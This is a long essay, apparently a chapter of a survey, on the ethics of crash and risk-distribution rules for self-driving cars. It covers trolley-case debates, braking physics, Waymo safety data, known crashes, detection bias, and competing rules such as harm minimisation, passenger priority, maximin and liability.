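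Frick recognises this kind of difficulty in a mining example. We can rescue one trapped miner, or spend the money on safety and cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for everyone who will work in the mine. With 100 future miners, he would rescue the trapped man, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000, it would save 20, and he accepts that contractualism alone "goes too far" if it still favours the rescue. He would count the total loss of life as a separate consideration. Rüger objects that this is ad hoc, and that defenders of the ex post view could amend their theory in the same way. For the town, Frick's added consideration would mean that prospects alone do not settle the matter.

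Another response is to ask people to choose as if they did not know whether they would ride. Harsanyi used this device to argue for utilitarianism. Someone who has an equal chance of being any of $N$ people has an expected utility of $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i U_i$, the average, so she should want the rule that makes the average highest. In the town, that means minimising deaths however few people ride. But Hübner and White point out that Harsanyi imposes ignorance as a moral requirement, to make the choice fair, whereas Gogoll and Müller treat it as a fact about drivers, who cannot foresee their place in a crash. This factual claim is only partly true, because a person who never rides in a driverless car knows that she will not be its passenger, even though she does not know which crash she will be in. If we tell her to ignore this, we are asking her to be impartial and can no longer say that the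 rule serves her own interests.

The town could also compensate the people who lose. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that contractualists who judge rules by people's prospects in advance cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky activities are owed anything. In the simple version of the town, where everyone rides, it is unclear what complaint the passenger's family has if the rule was justifiable to her before the crash. Most people would still think that the company should compensate them.

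Differences in risk can also build up without anyone intending them. In an emergency, one human driver may swerve where another brakes, but every car in a fleet runs the same software. If that software slightly favours paths that endanger cyclists, cyclists will carry the extra risk wherever the company operates, for as long as it uses that version. A court that examines crashes one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them, because each time the car took the path with the least expected harm. The pattern would appear only when someone added the crashes up. The average risk for a whole town can fall while the risk for one group rises, so a company would need separate figures for cyclists, wheelchair users, children and anyone else who encounters its cars in a different way before it could claim that a rule benefits everyone in advance.

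## Do self-driving cars really face choices between people?

Ten times a year in the hypothetical town, a driverless car had to kill either its passenger or three pedestrians. Critics doubt that such crashes happen, or that thinking about them helps anyone program a car.

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, start with a case that looks like a trolley case. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The collision will kill all five unless the car swerves onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids give three reasons for thinking the resemblance is misleading.

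The bystander at the switch in a trolley case decides alone, in seconds, and may consider only a few stipulated facts. A car's program comes from a long process that should involve engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and the public, who can consider anything they think relevant. Trolley cases also leave out moral and legal responsibility, which a car's makers have to consider in advance because people will ask who was to blame after a real crash. Finally, the bystander knows what will happen, whereas a car's program has to deal with uncertainty about how heavily loaded the truck is, whether its driver will brake at the last moment, how slippery the road is and whether the pedestrian will jump clear. Many people who would condemn a swerve that was certain to kill the pedestrian might accept one with a 1% chance of killing him, and verdicts about trolley cases do not settle how high a risk is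 acceptable.

### Are trolley cases any use?

Keeling (2019) replies in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that a case can be useful even if it never happens. The ideal gas law predicts fairly well how real gases behave, even though it assumes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide, and no real gas has such particles. Trolley cases similarly simplify, so that they isolate one moral consideration at a time.

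Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could accelerate into him, which would kill him but deflect the motorcycle. If only minimising harm mattered, the car would have to do this. Keeling thinks it would be permissible for the car to brake instead, so something else must matter, such as the difference between killing people and letting them die. Real crashes have other morally relevant features, but this difference can still matter alongside them.

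Keeling answers the point about risk with expected utility theory, under which the car should choose the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i),$$

where $cr(\omega_i)$ is the probability the car gives to each possible situation $\omega_i$ and $u(x_i)$ is the moral value of what the action would lead to there. Trolley cases help us to work out $u$, and we cannot calculate expected value without it.

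This works only if the value of a risky action depends entirely on the values of its possible outcomes. The case of the three patients makes that doubtful, because the formula, like the Principle of Full Information, would rule out the drug that halves everyone's risk. Keeling defines outcomes broadly, so he could perhaps include each patient's chances in them. But then, as Nyholm and Smids claimed, verdicts about cases where the outcome is certain would not be enough to settle the risky case.

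Keeling does accept the practical criticism that some philosophers' procedures assume the number of people in a crash and their odds of survival are known, when no car will be able to determine these reliably. He thinks philosophers should instead tell engineers which considerations matter.

His method also requires the verdicts to be trustworthy, which there is some reason to doubt. Most people say you may not push the heavy man off the footbridge. But the psychologist Joshua Greene found that a majority would let you throw a switch that drops him through a trapdoor onto the track. It is hard to think of a respectable moral principle that separates the two. After half a century, no explanation of the trolley verdicts has won general agreement, and perhaps they depend on things that do not matter morally. If so, we should be equally suspicious of our verdicts about imaginary car crashes,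 which are very similar cases. We would do better to begin with more general judgements, for example that it is worse to kill more people, or that drivers should not shift their own risks onto cyclists and pedestrians.

This advice seems sound for the more elaborate cases. It helps little with the truck case, because the two general judgements just mentioned conflict there, and people usually decide between conflicting principles by looking at cases. It would also be odd to become less sure that the surgeon must not kill his patient just because nobody can explain the trapdoor case.

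Nyholm has since become more favorable to the comparison. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), he argues that it is at least indirectly useful, since working out how crashes differ from trolley cases shows what matters in crashes. Lawlor goes further in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2021). He says the whole point of the method is to compare cases to find out which differences matter.

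### Braking or swerving

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), suspects that cars will rarely face the choices these cases describe. A car going slowly enough to choose can often avoid the crash, or can hit a wall without killing its passenger. A car going fast enough to kill everyone concerned probably has too little control to choose whom it hits. He says this worry depends on engineering facts, which others have examined.

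An engineer at Google's research division said in 2016 that the answer is almost always to "slam on the brakes". Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, explains why. A car depends on the limited grip between its tyres and the road both to slow down and to turn, so any grip used for steering is not available for braking. If the car needs more grip than is available, its tyres slide, and sliding tyres grip less well than rolling ones.

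Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) on a dry road when a man steps out 15 metres ahead. Assume that the car takes half a second to respond and that its tyres can slow or turn it at no more than 7 m/s². It travels 6.7 metres before the brakes act and needs another

$$\frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 12.8 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. That makes 19.5 metres, so it will hit him. But it has 8.3 metres in which to brake, and by then its speed is down to

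$$\sqrt{13.4^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 8.3} \approx 8 \text{ metres per second},$$

or about 18 mph.

If the car uses all its grip to steer instead, it reaches the man 0.62 seconds after it starts to turn. In that time it can move sideways by only $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 7 \times 0.62^2 \approx 1.3$ metres. If it has to move two metres to miss him, it still hits him at about 30 mph. Davnall cites research in which a pedestrian's risk of death was more than five times as high at 50 km/h (31 mph) as at 30 km/h (19 mph), which is roughly the difference between these two impacts.

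The physics is less decisive on a fast road. Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so the limit on them is approximately

$$a_{\text{brake}}^2 + a_{\text{steer}}^2 \le a_{\text{max}}^2,$$

and a little steering costs hardly any braking. If the same car is doing 60 mph and someone appears 50 metres ahead, braking alone brings it down to about 32 mph before it hits him. If it uses about a fifth of its grip to steer, it can move two metres to the side and pass him at about 33 mph, although it must then straighten up. If somebody else is standing in that space, the car hits that person almost as slowly as it would have hit the first. So a choice between people is physically possible here, and an argument for staying in lane needs more than the limit on grip.

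Davnall has other arguments. A car that brakes while turning is more likely to spin, and a spinning car may hit things side-on, which is far more dangerous for the people inside. In a 30 mph impact, a driver's risk of death is about 3% from the front and 25% from the side. People also react, so schoolchildren who have run into the road may jump back towards the pavement and into the path of a car that has swerved to avoid them. The car also cannot reliably count a crowd, because its sensors see people from the side and those in front hide those behind. To find out more about the people, such as their health or occupation, it would need constant access to everyone's personal data.

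Davnall's conclusion covers collisions that involve only one vehicle. When a truck is coming head-on, braking to a halt does little to reduce the force of the impact, and mounting a low kerb might be safer. If a tarpaulin blows across the road in front of a car that a lorry is tailgating, the car would do better to hit the tarpaulin than to brake as hard as it can. Google's test cars were hit from behind by another vehicle in seven of their 12 crashes in the 19 months before February 2016. One possible reason is that the cars did not slow down in the way that human drivers expected.

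Lawlor's case against swerving does not depend on how tyres perform. In one example, seven people are waiting to cross a road. One woman runs and gets safely into the far lane, which is empty. Five people follow her too late and are in the car's path, while the last, a man, stays on the pavement. The car can brake and hit the five, swerve into the far lane and hit the woman, or swerve onto the pavement and hit the man. Hardly anyone would choose to hit the man, but if only the number of victims mattered, hitting him would be no worse than hitting the woman.

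Lawlor explains this by treating some places as safe spaces, which a car may not enter if doing so would put someone at risk. The pavement is the clearest example, but he extends the idea to anyone who is where they are allowed to be, including the woman in the far lane. If cars swerved to minimise casualties, the five people who misjudged the traffic would in effect get her killed. He prefers this rule to one based on blame because a car cannot detect whether someone stepped into the road, fell or was blown there.

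He then applies it to the truck, with probabilities. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90% chance of a collision that would give each of the five passengers a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, the pedestrian has a 1% chance of dying. Lawlor thinks the car should not swerve, because 1% is far from negligible. Similarly, he says, a surgeon may not save five patients by performing a procedure on a healthy man, without his consent, that has a 1% chance of killing him.

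Lawlor's rule has a serious drawback. The expected number of deaths is $5 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 = 1.8$ if the car stays in its lane and 0.01 if it swerves, so following the rule makes it 180 times higher. The comparison with the surgeon is also weaker than it looks, since the surgeon uses the healthy man's body to save the others and the car does not use the pedestrian. Lawlor acknowledges that the cases differ but thinks his opponents must show that the differences matter, and this one plausibly does. He also does not say what would count as a negligible risk. What his rule permits depends on this, because even ordinary driving past a pedestrian puts her at some risk.

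Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also concludes that braking should be the default, but because of uncertainty. A car that swerves needs a reliable estimate of the danger it is creating, including danger to people it has not detected. If it leaves the road, it must also judge the surface, the obstacles and the chance of rolling over. Hölzer finds support in a United Nations regulation for cars that keep themselves in lane. It allows an evasive manoeuvre only if this is at least as safe as braking for everyone, does not cause a collision with another road user in the car's predicted path, and does not force another vehicle to brake at an unmanageable rate. These conditions allow a car to swerve into an empty space but not into one person to save five.

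Hölzer holds that braking is the right response only "until such uncertainties can be adequately managed". He asks how much harm a car may cause to people in the next lane in order to save those in its own, but does not answer. Better sensors would weaken his argument and much of Davnall's, but would not affect Lawlor's.

### Ordinary driving

Even a car that always brakes in its lane distributes risk throughout its journey. Himmelreich thinks philosophers should pay more attention to this than to unavoidable crashes. His main example is a car approaching a crosswalk that it cannot see properly. Slowing down a lot makes pedestrians safer but delays the traffic behind. A fleet of self-driving cars applies one policy for this trade-off at every crosswalk, while a human driver judges it by feel.

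Suppose that, for the last 50 metres before such crossings, a fleet can drive at either 30 mph or 20 mph. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead, the car in the calculation above hits them at 18 mph if it was doing 30. If it was doing 20, it stops in about 10 metres and hits nobody. Slowing down costs just under two seconds each time. Now suppose that the fleet passes a million such crossings a day, and that someone steps out at that distance once in ten million passes:

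| Approach speed | People hit per year | Extra travel time per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 mph | about 36 | none |
| 20 mph | 0 | about 189,000 hours |

Avoiding one collision takes about 5,200 hours of other people's time. Whoever sets the speed has decided whether avoiding a collision is worth that much time. These are choices between people, even though the people can't be identified in advance and no car ever has to select a victim.

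The position of a car within its lane raises the same issue. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 1.7 metres to move sideways. The more space it leaves for a cyclist, the closer it comes to the traffic on its other side. A patent Google obtained in 2014 describes a car that moves closer to the smaller vehicle when travelling between a large one and a small one. This may well reduce total harm, because hitting a truck is worse than hitting a small car. But over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without anyone having asked either group.

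*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024) points out that neither philosophy nor engineering is well prepared for such decisions. Philosophers who discuss unavoidable crashes treat the collision as certain and consider only how bad it will be, while engineers concentrate on making collisions less likely. But every manoeuvre in traffic changes both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and these changes differ from person to person.

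Himmelreich objects to having self-driving cars copy good human drivers. Drivers' willingness to give way to pedestrians varies with the pedestrian's race and age and with the income of the area, so a car that learned from them could learn this too. Manufacturers in the United States also have a financial reason to make their cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones, because damages depend partly on the victim's lost earnings.

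### The record so far

The best evidence about how driverless cars affect different road users comes from Waymo, which has published figures for more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of June 2026. It compares crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers, and counts crashes regardless of fault. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. According to Waymo, an earlier study of 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, accepted for publication by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, also found large reductions for people outside cars.

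The table sets those results beside Waymo's more recent breakdown. The last column is calculated from the company's percentages and totals.

| People injured | Reduction, 56.7 million miles | Reduction, recent figures | Crashes avoided | Crashes that happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians | 92% | 93% | 87 | 6 or 7 |
| Cyclists | 82% | 86% | 56 | about 9 |
| Motorcyclists | 82% | 82% | 36 | about 8 |

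All three groups are much safer around these cars than around human drivers, so there is no sign that Waymo has protected its passengers at the expense of people on foot or on two wheels. However, the numbers in the last column are small, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The figures may not hold for country roads or for other companies' cars.

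Crash totals cannot show whether a car ever had to choose between people, and they probably include no such case anyway. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* quotes an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If one trolley case arose every 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year. At that illustrative rate, Waymo's 270 million miles would be expected to produce 0.02 cases. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that they do not occur.

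Investigations of individual collisions reveal more about what goes wrong. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. As Nyholm notes, she was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was travelling at about 43 mph and was still more than 100 metres away, and a car like the one in the calculation above could have stopped in under 40 metres. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her previous path each time the classification changed. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety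 driver, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at her phone.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car was supposed to move out of traffic after a side impact.

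In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had driven cautiously enough near a school at drop-off time.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the car could have protected one person only by endangering another. In Tempe, the car needed to recognise a pedestrian and slow down, and in San Francisco, the car needed to stay where it was. In Santa Monica, as at Himmelreich's crosswalk, the question is how fast the car should approach. These collisions suggest that engineers' assumptions about ordinary situations have so far mattered more than any rule about whom to hit, though three well-known cases are not a representative sample.

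### People the software fails to see

One such assumption is that the software detects everyone equally well. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors from the research literature on more than 8,000 street images in which they had labelled people by age, gender and skin tone. The proportion of children the detectors missed was about 20% higher than the proportion of adults. The evidence on skin tone is less clear. The study's first version, from 2023, reported a difference in accuracy of about 7.5% between people with lighter and darker skin, but the revised version identifies age as the main problem.

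These detectors used only camera images. Lidar and radar do not depend on visible skin colour in the same way, so a car that combines all three may do better. But a small child behind a parked van is still easier to miss than an adult. Waymo's breakdown does not separate children from adults or report skin tone, so it cannot show whether the company's cars have closed these gaps.

Late detection can do as much damage as no detection. If the car in the 30 mph example takes half a second longer to recognise a child than a grown man, it travels another 6.7 metres before braking and hits the child at 28 mph instead of 18. A rule requiring the car to brake equally hard for everyone would still leave children in much greater danger.

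## Whose safety should the car protect when a collision cannot be avoided?

Two people step into the road in front of a driverless taxi, too close for it to stop. On one side of the road is a concrete barrier, and on the other is a pavement where a woman is waiting for a bus. The taxi has one passenger, and it can still follow any of three trajectories. Suppose its software estimates everyone's chance of death as follows:

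| Option | Passenger | Each of the two pedestrians | Woman on the pavement | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake in lane | 1% | 40% | 0 | 0.81 |
| Hit the barrier | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Mount the pavement | 1% | 0 | 50% | 0.51 |

The last column adds up the chances, so braking would result in $0.01 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.81$ deaths on average. The numbers are invented, and a real car's estimates would be much less certain. But even with perfect estimates, people who propose crash rules would disagree about this case, and each of the three options has defenders.

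### Counting deaths

Under harm minimisation, the taxi mounts the pavement. In a hundred crashes like this one, about 51 people would die if the cars mounted the pavement, 60 if they hit the barrier and 81 if they braked. The ex ante argument also supports the rule, at least where everyone is equally likely to be in each position. Someone equally likely to be any of the four people has a 12.75% chance of dying if the car mounts the pavement, 15% if it hits the barrier and just over 20% if it brakes.

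A car that also counts injuries needs some way of comparing them. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or start a rock slide that will wreck a thousand parked cars. He thinks the driver should start the slide, however large the owners' total losses. He would count a harm only if it is serious enough compared with the harm on the other side. A car could approximate this by sorting harms into five classes, from death down to damage to replaceable property. It would minimise the chance of death first and move to the next class only when that chance was negligible. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as negligible, because without a threshold a tiny difference in the risk of death would outweigh any number of lost limbs.

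Lin describes a case in which harm minimisation seems unfair. A car is about to crash and can swerve into either of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. To minimise harm, the car should hit the rider with the helmet, because he is less likely to die. Suppose the collision would kill a rider with a helmet 30% of the time and a rider without one 50% of the time. If neither wore a helmet, the car could choose between them at random, and each would have a 25% chance of dying. If one of them wore a helmet, the car would hit him, so his risk in this crash would rise to 30% and the other rider's would fall to zero.

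Lin thinks this penalises people for being responsible and may encourage some riders to go without helmets. Buyers might likewise avoid makes of car known for safety if other cars were programmed to hit them. He compares such programs to targeting algorithms because they systematically select certain people or vehicles to hit. The worry about incentives is probably exaggerated, since a helmet protects its wearer in every other kind of crash and this kind would be very rare, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fairness. A company could program its cars to ignore helmets and toss the coin, which would raise the average chance of a death from 30% to 40%. But if these crashes are too rare to affect anyone's decision to wear a helmet, they are also too rare for the coin toss to cause many more deaths, so ignoring helmets seems reasonable.

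### The passenger first

In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a manager at Mercedes-Benz, suggested that a driverless car should put its occupants first. Part of his reasoning, quoted in Leben's *Ethics for Robots* (2019), was that if you know you can save at least one person, you should "save the one in the car". A car can predict fairly reliably how well its body will protect the people inside, but can only roughly estimate what will happen to people outside. The *Daily Mail* reported that Mercedes cars would run over a child. Leben suspects that the opposite answer would have produced an equally bad headline about a car that might kill its owner.

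In the taxi example, passenger priority rules out the barrier but does not decide between braking and mounting the pavement, because the passenger's risk is 1% either way. A strict version of the rule would be hard to defend if those figures differed even slightly. If mounting the pavement cut the passenger's risk from 1% to 0.9%, the taxi would have to drive at the woman waiting for the bus, giving her a 50% chance of death to reduce the passenger's risk by one in a thousand.

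The obvious fix is to give the passenger extra weight instead of absolute priority. Suppose the car minimises $wP + O$, where $P$ is the passenger's chance of death, $O$ is the sum of everyone else's, and $w$ is the passenger's weight. If $w$ is 1 or more, the taxi mounts the pavement, as it would under harm minimisation. If $w$ is below about 0.85, it hits the barrier, because $0.6w$ is less than $0.01w + 0.5$. No value of $w$ makes it brake, because mounting the pavement is at least as safe for the passenger and safer for the others taken together. Anyone who wants the taxi to brake has to object either to adding up the risks or to what the other options do to the passenger and the bystander.

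In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey argues that passenger priority would be unfair to people in ordinary cars. In one of his cases, a bus driver on a cliff road swerves around an animal and into the path of an automated car. If the car carries on, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance that the bus will go over the edge with 31 people on board. If the car steers into the cliff wall, its single occupant has a 10% chance of dying and the bus will almost certainly be safe. Putting the occupant first would therefore lead to about 28 expected deaths on the bus in order to avoid 0.1 expected deaths in the car.

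This can happen without the car touching the bus. Berkey thinks automated cars could often shift danger onto human drivers this way, because the cars can use far more data to predict what drivers will do. A company's own crash figures might not include the resulting crashes.

Berkey thinks companies should instead spread road risks equally among everyone vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. Reducing total harm is one such reason, so his principle usually favours the same choice as harm minimisation when two vehicles are about to collide. He also thinks people in vehicles should probably bear more risk than pedestrians and cyclists, because they impose more. These two reasons conflict in the taxi example, where steering onto the pavement minimises expected deaths but steering into the barrier spares everyone on foot. The difference is only 0.09 expected deaths,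 so Berkey might well accept the barrier, but his principle includes no threshold for when the difference becomes too large.

People who switch to automated cars make the roads safer for everybody, so they arguably deserve some priority over people who keep driving. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) even argue that under certain conditions driving an ordinary car will become like driving drunk, and therefore impermissible. Berkey agrees that users of automated cars would have a legitimate claim to some priority if everyone had roughly equal access to them. But he expects wealthier people to have most of the access at first, and he does not think they may increase their own safety at the expense of people who cannot afford to switch. He is also troubled that carmakers already sell large SUVs that protect the people inside and endanger those in smaller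 cars. Driverless taxis weaken the link between wealth and access because riders don't have to buy the car, though how much depends on the fares.

A defender of passenger priority could reply that even cars that favour their occupants would make everyone safer than they are now, and that people may refuse to use any other kind. Berkey would accept such cars if the only alternative were to keep things as they are, but he thinks companies could instead persuade customers that a fairly programmed car is still much safer than driving. He thinks it would be wrong for any company to be the first to sell cars that favour their occupants, but that once one has, the others are probably free to follow, because their customers would otherwise go to the rival. This seems too permissive. If a company refused to follow and kept even some of its customers, the cars it sold them would endanger fewer people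 than the ones it would otherwise have sold them.

### The person with the worst chance

Leben's own rule comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be. He argued that they would use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst-off person does best. Leben applies this to people's chances of survival in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The procedure, as explained in Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), has three steps:

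1. For each action, find the lowest chance of survival that it gives anyone.
2. Take the action for which this lowest chance is highest.
3. If several actions tie, compare the next-lowest chances, and so on. If that never separates them, choose between them at random.

In the taxi example, the lowest chance of survival for anyone is 60% if the car brakes, 40% if it hits the barrier and 50% if it mounts the pavement. So the taxi brakes, although braking has the most expected deaths. If the taxi mounted the pavement, the woman there could complain that she would be worse off than anybody would be if it braked. Neither pedestrian can make that complaint about braking, and their two weaker complaints do not combine to outweigh hers.

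The rule would require the same choice if there were 20 pedestrians, each with a 40% chance of death, and braking led to about eight deaths. Very small differences in the chance of survival can also decide the choice. In the example from Philosophical Disquisitions, a car can brake and hit four pedestrians, who would each have a 5% chance of survival, or swerve into a wall and leave its passenger with a 1% chance. Under maximin it hits the pedestrians, which results in about 3.8 expected deaths instead of 1. If the two percentages were swapped, it would hit the wall, though the expected deaths from each option would hardly change. Maximin also favours people who take fewer precautions, as in the helmet case. Leben replies that such situations are rare and that precautions are beneficial in all the others.

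Leben replies to the objection about numbers that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently, and that people who really did not know who they would be might want maximin. The first point is true but does not favour maximin over its rivals. The second is doubtful, as Keeling argues in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). He makes the standard assumption that if you would rather be unhurt than break a leg, and would rather break a leg than die, you would accept some very small chance of death to avoid the broken leg. Someone who looked only at the worst possible outcome would never accept it. Keeling also doubts that a chance of survival is the kind of good that Rawls's principle was about. Everybody has reason to want survival itself, but Leben asks people to choose between gambles on it.

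Suppose you were choosing for the taxi from behind the veil, with an equal chance of being each of the four people. Maximin would require you to accept a 20% chance of death instead of 13%, because that keeps the risk in every position to at most 40%. But you will occupy only one position, and it is hard to see why you should care how your 13% is divided among the four. Leben could follow Rawls and withhold the odds of being each person, though it would be strange to do that and still tell you the car's estimate of everybody's chance of survival.

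The result also depends on when we look for the worst-off person. If everyone in a town is equally likely to be in each of the four positions, everyone's yearly risk is lowest when the cars mount the pavement. Someone who applied maximin to yearly risks would therefore choose the pavement, while Leben, who applies it within each crash, has the car brake. *Towards Just AI Systems*, a forum post about Rawls and algorithms, argues more generally that even if each separate system meets Rawls's principle, the whole arrangement may not.

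### People outside the collision

Neither maximin nor harm minimisation gives the woman on the pavement extra protection for standing where cars are not supposed to go. Hübner and White would forbid cars to draw "uninvolved" people into a crash and would require them to minimise harm among everyone else, so the taxi may not mount the pavement. Whether it should brake or hit the barrier depends on which of their two definitions of "uninvolved" is used.

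One definition of "uninvolved" starts from the idea that people have a stronger right not to be harmed than to be helped. On this definition, people are uninvolved if they would be unaffected when the car takes no action. If we treat braking in lane as taking no action, the woman on the pavement is uninvolved, and the passenger is very nearly uninvolved, since their risk would be only 1%. Steering into the barrier would then sacrifice an uninvolved person to save two involved ones, so the taxi should brake. Hübner and White do not draw this conclusion. They suggest that the definition would forbid swerving into places where people are, which would not rule out steering into the barrier, because nobody is standing there.

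The other definition depends on what people can reasonably expect and draws on a trolley case that Thomson published in 1976. The five people on the main track are workmen who know about the danger and earn extra pay for it. The man on the side track is picnicking there because the mayor invited him and promised it was safe. Thomson thought the mayor should not turn the trolley towards him. A person on the pavement can expect to be safe from cars in much the same way, whereas a passenger has chosen to enter traffic. Under this definition the passenger counts as involved, so the taxi compares 0.81 with 0.60 and hits the barrier.

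Hübner and White deliberately leave the choice of definition open, but that choice determines whether the passenger's chance of death is 1% or 60%. The second definition seems more suitable for cars, because it is unclear what "no action" means for a machine whose software always controls its brakes and steering, and braking hard is surely an action.

An absolute constraint of this kind, such as Lawlor's safe spaces, might require a car to let ten people die to avoid putting a bystander at slight risk. Hübner and White argue that a fixed constraint relies less on uncertain calculations. It also makes it easier for other drivers to predict what the car will do, and for investigators to work out afterwards why it did it. These are good reasons for a simple rule about pavements, but weaker reasons for allowing no exceptions, since people could probably learn to predict a car that mounts the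 pavement only when the risk to anyone there is very small.

### Who created the danger?

Kauppinen thinks the car should also take account of why the collision is about to happen. In a case he calls Reckless, three students racing each other home after a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath and hit Sven, who is walking back to work. In Lost Runners, the three are running a marathon and have taken a wrong turn because of a misleading sign, so they reasonably believe the road is closed to traffic. Kauppinen thinks the driver should spare Sven in the first case and hit the lone pedestrian in the second.

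Kauppinen argues that people can become liable to harm, meaning they lose their right not to be harmed, without deserving it or being to blame. They are liable if they voluntarily did something they could have known would create a dangerous situation and had a reasonable alternative. The students, unlike the runners, meet these conditions. If the danger has to fall on somebody, Kauppinen thinks it should fall on the people whose choice created it, unless other moral considerations outweigh this.

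So the taxi should brake if the pedestrians ran out recklessly. If they are innocent, the person most responsible for the danger may be the passenger. Kauppinen imagines a well-maintained automated car that goes out of control and can either hit a sunbather in a park or drive its user into a ravine. The user did nothing wrong, but he chose to travel in a heavy, fast machine and should have known that it might endanger someone. Other philosophers have objected that he is merely unlucky, and no different from users whose cars did not crash. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may excuse him from blame but does not make it fair for the sunbather to suffer for his choice.

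Because the user's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen would ideally divide the risk, perhaps with a program that endangers the user four times out of five and the sunbather one time out of five. If the taxi used the same odds to choose between the barrier and braking, the passenger would have a 48% chance of death and each pedestrian an 8% chance, for a total of 0.64 expected deaths.

A human driver whose car is heading towards the sunbather might be allowed to stay on course instead of steering into the ravine, since morality may not require people to give up their lives. Kauppinen denies that a programmer may write this permission into a car, because the programmer's own life is not at stake. He also assumes that a car should only do what a human driver would be permitted to do. This assumption is close to the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which compares the machine with an impartial human.

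The main difficulty is that the taxi cannot detect why the pedestrians are in the road, and it may also lack information about its own passenger. A child whose parents put her in the taxi did not choose the risk, and somebody on the way to hospital may have had no reasonable alternative, so neither would be liable under Kauppinen's conditions. He accepts that near-future cars cannot recognise recklessness, and sees this as a reason to restrict them in busy areas or have humans take over there. But humans are good at such judgements mainly when they have time to look. A startled driver with a second or two to react is unlikely to work out whether the people in front of her are reckless or lost. Kauppinen allows that a large enough reduction in harm might justify some mistakes of this kind.

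### Giving everyone a chance

Both Kauppinen's lottery and Leben's tie-break use chance to choose between people. In *Recognize Everyone's Interests* (2021), the business ethicist Tobey Scharding makes a more general case for letting everyone's interests count. She argues that killing the smaller group only because it is smaller disrespects the people in it. Her own rule would probably kill fewer people too, but not on the basis of numbers alone.

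In a weighted lottery, the car picks one person at random and does whatever is best for that person. If it must hit either one person or five, it spares the five in five cases out of six. On average 1.67 people die, compared with one if the car always spares the five. But the one person has a one-in-six chance of being spared, so he cannot say that his interests counted for nothing.

The taxi example is more complicated, because each person has two equally good options. The pedestrians, for instance, are safe whether the car hits the barrier or mounts the pavement. If the car breaks such ties by picking a second person, and a third if necessary, it brakes with probability 1/6, hits the barrier with probability 5/12 and mounts the pavement with probability 5/12. The expected number of deaths is about 0.60, the same as for the barrier.

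One objection to having the car choose by lottery is that more people would die for little gain in fairness, because a rule of always saving the larger group already gave everyone a chance to benefit when the engineers wrote it. This objection is weaker if some people are usually in the smaller group, as a cyclist who always rides alone might be.

### The duties drivers already have

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, thinks the social contract between road users already contains the answer to these cases, so we do not need a new moral theory. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he says this contract is set out in traffic laws and the courts' interpretation of them. He developed the idea with engineers at Ford, which has a policy of always following the law, and their work led to *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues,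 2022).

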